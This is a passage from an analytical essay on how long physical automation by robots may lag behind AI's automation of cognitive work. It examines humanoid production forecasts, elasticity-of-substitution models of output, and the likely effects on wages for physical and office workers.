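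Binder answers the objection that robots have poor hands by arguing that companies won't keep processes designed for human workers. They can mount tools directly on robot arms and design products that machines can assemble easily. This is persuasive for factories, which are what an industrial explosion mainly needs. Such redesign helps much less in an old house or a hospital ward. Robot production could therefore grow very quickly while people continue to do much of today's manual work.

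General models have improved so quickly at controlling robots in 2026 that the assumption is easier to believe than it was a year ago. Even if it is correct, manufacturers would still have to build the reducers and factories, so it removes only one of the reasons for a slow build-up.

### Forecasts of the gap

Forecasters rarely predict the delay between cognitive and physical automation directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. Both questions included physical work, so the 69-year difference does not measure the delay between cognitive and physical automation, though it is sometimes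 read that way. Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too.

Newer forecasts give much earlier dates for cognitive ability. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. This forecast is about capability, so it could come true even if employers had handed little of that work to AI by then.

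Forecasts for robots mostly count machines.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | July 2024 | 38,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 |
| IDC | April 2026 | Over 510,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 |
| Bank of America | Reported September 2026 | 1.2 million humanoids shipped by 2030 |
| IFR | September 2026 | 806,000 industrial robots installed in 2029 |

The first figure comes from Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024). By Counterpoint's count, makers passed it in the first nine months of 2026, four years early. Omdia now expects more than a million robots a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune. The forecast in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) requires growth of about 75% a year from 54,000 in 2026, and Bank of America's requires slightly more than doubling each year. Neither forecast measures how much work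 the robots will do, and a humanoid that dances in a shopping centre counts the same as one that packs boxes.

Combined, the forecasts suggest that makers will have built 100 million humanoid robots roughly six to eight years after AI can do nearly all cognitive work. Suppose AI reaches that point by the end of 2027 and can run robots equally well, which sets off the surge in demand. If humanoid production then rises steadily to between 3 and 10 million a year by the end of 2030, makers will have built roughly 3 to 8 million by then. Working at human speed for 6,000 hours a year, those robots would do the work of at most about 25 million people. If output doubled every year after that, the total built would reach 100 million between late 2033 and mid-2035. The delay would be shorter if manufacturers converted car plants as quickly as Todd imagines, and it would grow with each year that AI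 takes to learn to use its robots well.

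## What uneven automation does to output and wages

If AI can do nearly all cognitive work years before there are enough robots to do physical work, cognitive work becomes cheap and plentiful while physical work stays scarce. A building firm could get its drawings, permits and accounts in minutes, but building the roof would take as long as before. How much the economy gains in those years depends on how well extra cognitive work can substitute for physical work.

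### The limit set by physical work

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. For cognitive work C and physical work P, a common version is

Y = [a × Cʳ + (1 − a) × Pʳ]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

Here Y is output and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If C, P and Y all start at 1, a is cognitive work's initial share of income.

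Suppose a and s are both 0.5, so r is −1. Ten times as much cognitive work, with physical work unchanged, raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82 times its old level. Even unlimited cognitive work would only double output. In the tenfold case, physical work's share of income rises from 50% to 91%, because buyers bid up the price of whatever is scarce.

| Elasticity s | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | With 100 times | With unlimited cognitive work | Physical work's share of income at 10 times |
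|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30 | No limit | 24% |
| 10 | 5.28 | 47 | No limit | 11% |

The limit exists only if s is below 1, when the two kinds of work are complements. If s is above 1, a business can make up for having less physical work by using enough cognitive work, so output keeps growing and physical work's share of income shrinks.

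### Bottlenecks and weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) treats AI as the latest stage of automation and argues that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". It starts from Baumol's cost disease. When machines make some goods cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on services that still need as much labour as before, so further progress in making the cheap goods adds less and less to total output.

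Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share x of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − x))^(s/(1 − s))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output. If cognitive labour earns half of all wages, which is a rough assumption, it accounts for about a third of GDP, and automating all of it would add about 19% (Jones and Tonetti give 18%). The estimate for cognitive labour is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

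These calculations hold the list of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps people find new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

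Jones and Tonetti regard these two cases as extremes. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2% a year, well above recent US growth. The historical figures are also uncertain, because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period. If automation proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement about growth to weak links. But people who accept weak links can still disagree about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

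The timing matters so much because automating the last tasks raises output the most, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive machines double output if they do half of all tasks, multiply it by 10 if they do 90%, and multiply it by 100 if they do 99%. Automating one more percent of tasks therefore adds 2% to output when half are already automated, but doubles it when 98% are. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes more cautiously that the large gains won't come until machines do the vast majority of tasks. If physical tasks are automated last, most of the growth will come when robots can do them.

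### Estimates for automating remote work

Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* gives much higher estimates for an economy where AI does everything that people can do from home. GPT-4o classified 34% of the tasks in O\*NET as remote, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group.

Epoch AI then multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to jobs that can't be done remotely. US output doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, which Epoch AI considers too pessimistic, and grows more than tenfold if it is 10. Over a decade, the first increase would mean annual growth of about 7%, and the second more than 25%.

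A good part of the doubling comes from the people who change jobs. If remote tasks account for 34% of both pay and workers, the formula gives a 1.9-fold increase with these people's contribution and a 1.5-fold increase without it. At an elasticity of 10, their contribution hardly matters because extra AI can do almost anything they could.

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) models the whole economy. Investment in chips and research makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, near the middle of published estimates. With unlimited AI labour on a third of tasks and no increase in ordinary capital, output rises by 50% under these settings. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, as the model assumes by default, output nearly doubles.

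| Calculation | Elasticity | Work that AI takes over | Displaced workers | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | A third of GDP | Don't move | 1.19 |
| Epoch AI, low case | 0.5 | 34% of tasks | Half move | About 2 |
| GATE's default settings | 0.61 | A third of labour tasks | All move | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, high case | 10 | 34% of tasks | Half move | More than 10 |

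The results that assume complements are closer than the debate suggests, and part of the remaining difference is about where displaced workers go.

GATE is of little use for studying the gap between office work and manual work because it doesn't distinguish between them. Tasks in the model differ only in how much computing power they require, so AI with enough computing power automates plumbing as well as accounting. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out bottlenecks such as robotics, and presents its results as conditional on the assumptions, not as forecasts. If robotics lags, GATE will tend to predict growth too early.

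### How easily one kind of work replaces the other

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work, so researchers use estimates of similar elasticities instead. Jones and Tonetti use studies of capital and labour. One review of these studies finds an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. These figures are therefore upper limits for the elasticity between tasks.

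They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, which followed programmed rules, but weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job.

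Epoch AI's high figure relies partly on data from the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home, and GDP fell by only about 9%, much of which Epoch AI attributes to people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the production function to these data gives an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against trusting the exact number.

The pandemic is a poor test of whether remote work can substitute for physical work. It showed that many people could do their usual jobs from home, but their tasks stayed the same. Warehouse, farm and hospital workers kept going to work, so the economy never had to replace their work with remote work. GDP also leaves out some losses of quality. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, note that pupils did worse in school districts that taught online, although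 the teaching materials could be just as good.

Epoch AI's other evidence comes from a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most lie between 1 and 3, but the true figure may be closer to 4 because journals seem to have favoured low estimates. Education is only a rough proxy for whether a job can be done remotely, though. Surgeons are highly skilled but have to work in person, while many call centre workers have no degree and could work remotely.

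An elasticity below 1 therefore seems more likely in the first years, while businesses still have their current buildings, equipment and habits. It could rise as they find ways to avoid physical work, for example by replacing a site visit with a video call. But advice cannot replace some physical tasks, such as getting a patient to the bathroom.

Farming once accounted for most of the output of many countries and now makes up 1% to 2% of US GDP, because people who can afford plenty of food spend their extra money on other things. The British textile industry, by contrast, grew as power looms made cloth cheaper. Textiles are a less useful precedent for a whole economy, though, because Britain could sell its cloth to the rest of the world.

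Cheap cognitive work can still be valuable to the people who use it when its share of GDP shrinks. Coey (2025) argues that living standards can rise substantially even if total output grows slowly, provided AI transforms broad parts of the economy. A family that gets excellent legal advice for almost nothing is better off, even if the legal industry's share of GDP falls sharply.

### Whether physical work stays scarce

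The most doubtful assumption in the two-input example is that P stays fixed. A commenter on Kording's newsletter objects that if robots mainly lack intelligence, better AI will improve them almost as quickly as it improves software, and physical workers will lose their advantage. General-purpose models rapidly got better at controlling robot arms in 2026, which supports this objection, but intelligence isn't the only thing robots lack.

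Scarcity gives companies a reason to automate physical work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn from data that businesses generate as they work. If tasks are complements, more capital goes to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks can easily replace one another, capital may keep going to the tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation can stall after reaching only a small part of the economy. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks therefore holds back output while automation is uneven, but it also gives investors a stronger reason to automate the tasks that lag behind.

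Even so, robots would add little to the supply of physical labour at first, and displaced office workers could add more. Epoch AI puts the world's labour force at 3.6 billion. If two thirds of them do physical work, the humanoids that makers might have built by the end of 2030 would increase the supply of physical labour by about 1%, and 100 million humanoids working at human speed would increase it by about 12%. If half of the other 1.2 billion workers moved into physical jobs, they would increase it by 25%.

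*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes the gap has closed. It describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, for which it controls whatever machines it needs. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with food and energy production, and supplementary if it can, as with live performance. In this economy, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work.

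From then on, output grows as fast as computing power. A worker can't earn more than it would cost a machine to do the same work, so wages stop rising with output and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages are still at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave the AI economy, produce in the old way and earn more. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if those workers would need land or energy that the AI economy had made too expensive.

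These conclusions describe the end of the process, when machines can do every kind of bottleneck work. Until then, the people who do the remaining bottleneck work can earn much more than they will later.

### Jobs that mix both kinds of work

In a job that combines cognitive and physical tasks, automation can make a worker more valuable before it replaces them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together to give the quality of the result, so doing one task badly reduces the value of doing the others well.

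Suppose an electrician divides the day equally between planning and wiring. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and the result is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If software does the planning at the same quality of 0.5, the electrician can spend the whole day on wiring, which raises the quality of the wiring to 1 and doubles the result to 0.5. Because the software frees time for wiring, it is worth using if it plans more than half as well as the electrician. Below that level it makes the result worse, so a small improvement in the software can suddenly make it worth adopting.

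Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's income, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate how many people machines will displace. Workers benefit only if they still have valuable work to do. A bookkeeper whose tasks are all cognitive also gains when software takes over the first few, but loses the job when software takes over the last one.

Physical steps can also limit what AI contributes to the rest of a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI fully automates runs of consecutive steps, called chains, and how small improvements in AI can produce large jumps in productivity. A manual step breaks the chain. For example, an AI model could diagnose a faulty boiler, order the part and write the invoice, but somebody has to open the boiler in between.

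### Who gains, and for how long

Physical workers gain most if cognitive and physical work are complements, and less if many displaced office workers join them. A variant of the two-input example shows the size of both effects. Cognitive and physical workers start out equal in number and productivity, and cognitive work then increases tenfold. In this variant, physical output depends on workers and on a fixed stock of tools and buildings, and workers earn two thirds of the income from physical output.

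| Elasticity | Pay of physical workers if nobody moves | If half of office workers move into physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| 2 | 2.1 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| 10 | 1.2 times as high | Almost unchanged |

At an elasticity of 0.5, newcomers reduce the gain but are far from cancelling it. If the stock of tools and buildings also grows by half, pay is 3.0 times as high instead of 2.7. At an elasticity of 10, the same newcomers cancel nearly all of the gain. These figures are illustrative and leave out the half of office workers who don't find physical work.

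Physical workers' pay can also rise while workers as a whole receive a smaller share of income. In the top row with nobody moving, 91% of all income comes from physical work, but a third of that goes to the owners of tools and buildings. Workers receive about 61%, down from 83% at the start if office workers initially received all the income from cognitive work.

Kording and Marinescu examine a fuller version of this economy, in which AI takes over cognitive tasks one by one and workers move freely. With a fixed amount of AI capital, wages first rise because output grows, then fall as more people crowd into physical work. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of cognitive work and eventually level off. Wages therefore need not fall even when everyone changes jobs, but they are more likely to fall if AI displaces people faster than it raises output.

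Physical production capacity is limited in the simulations, so Kording and Marinescu recommend investing in it. A new nurse or builder contributes more when there is a ward or building site to work on. They also suggest slowing automation to allow time for this investment, although slower automation reduces output.

Office workers who lose their jobs probably can't move freely into all other work. They could start in warehouses or kitchens within weeks, so downward pressure on pay would begin there. Robots already do some of this work in controlled settings, which limits how much it can ever pay. Electricians, plumbers and nurses need training and often a licence, and much of their work happens in places that nobody can rearrange for a machine. Jones and Tonetti give two examples of tasks that people may keep for decades: rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through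 a confused night. Care work is easier to enter than electrical work, though, so its pay may rise less even if robots are no closer to doing it.

Restrepo's model suggests that if computing power is the constraint, automation spreads gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, and cheap machines are ready as soon as somebody works it out, workers who are still needed can earn large premiums, which vanish when machines can do the last task those workers depend on. Robots probably fall between the two cases, because manufacturers would need years to build them even after a sudden breakthrough in control.

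Once robots were plentiful and could do a plumber's work, their cost would cap the plumber's pay. For the slow $100,000 robot costed earlier, the cap would be $16.70 an hour plus the cost of help and installation. If makers need six to eight years after cognitive work is automated to build 100 million humanoids, many skilled trades could keep their wage premium for at least that long, because even 100 million robots would do only a fraction of the world's physical work. An electrician's apprenticeship typically takes four or five years, so an accountant who loses a job and retrains might not qualify until much of that period has passed.
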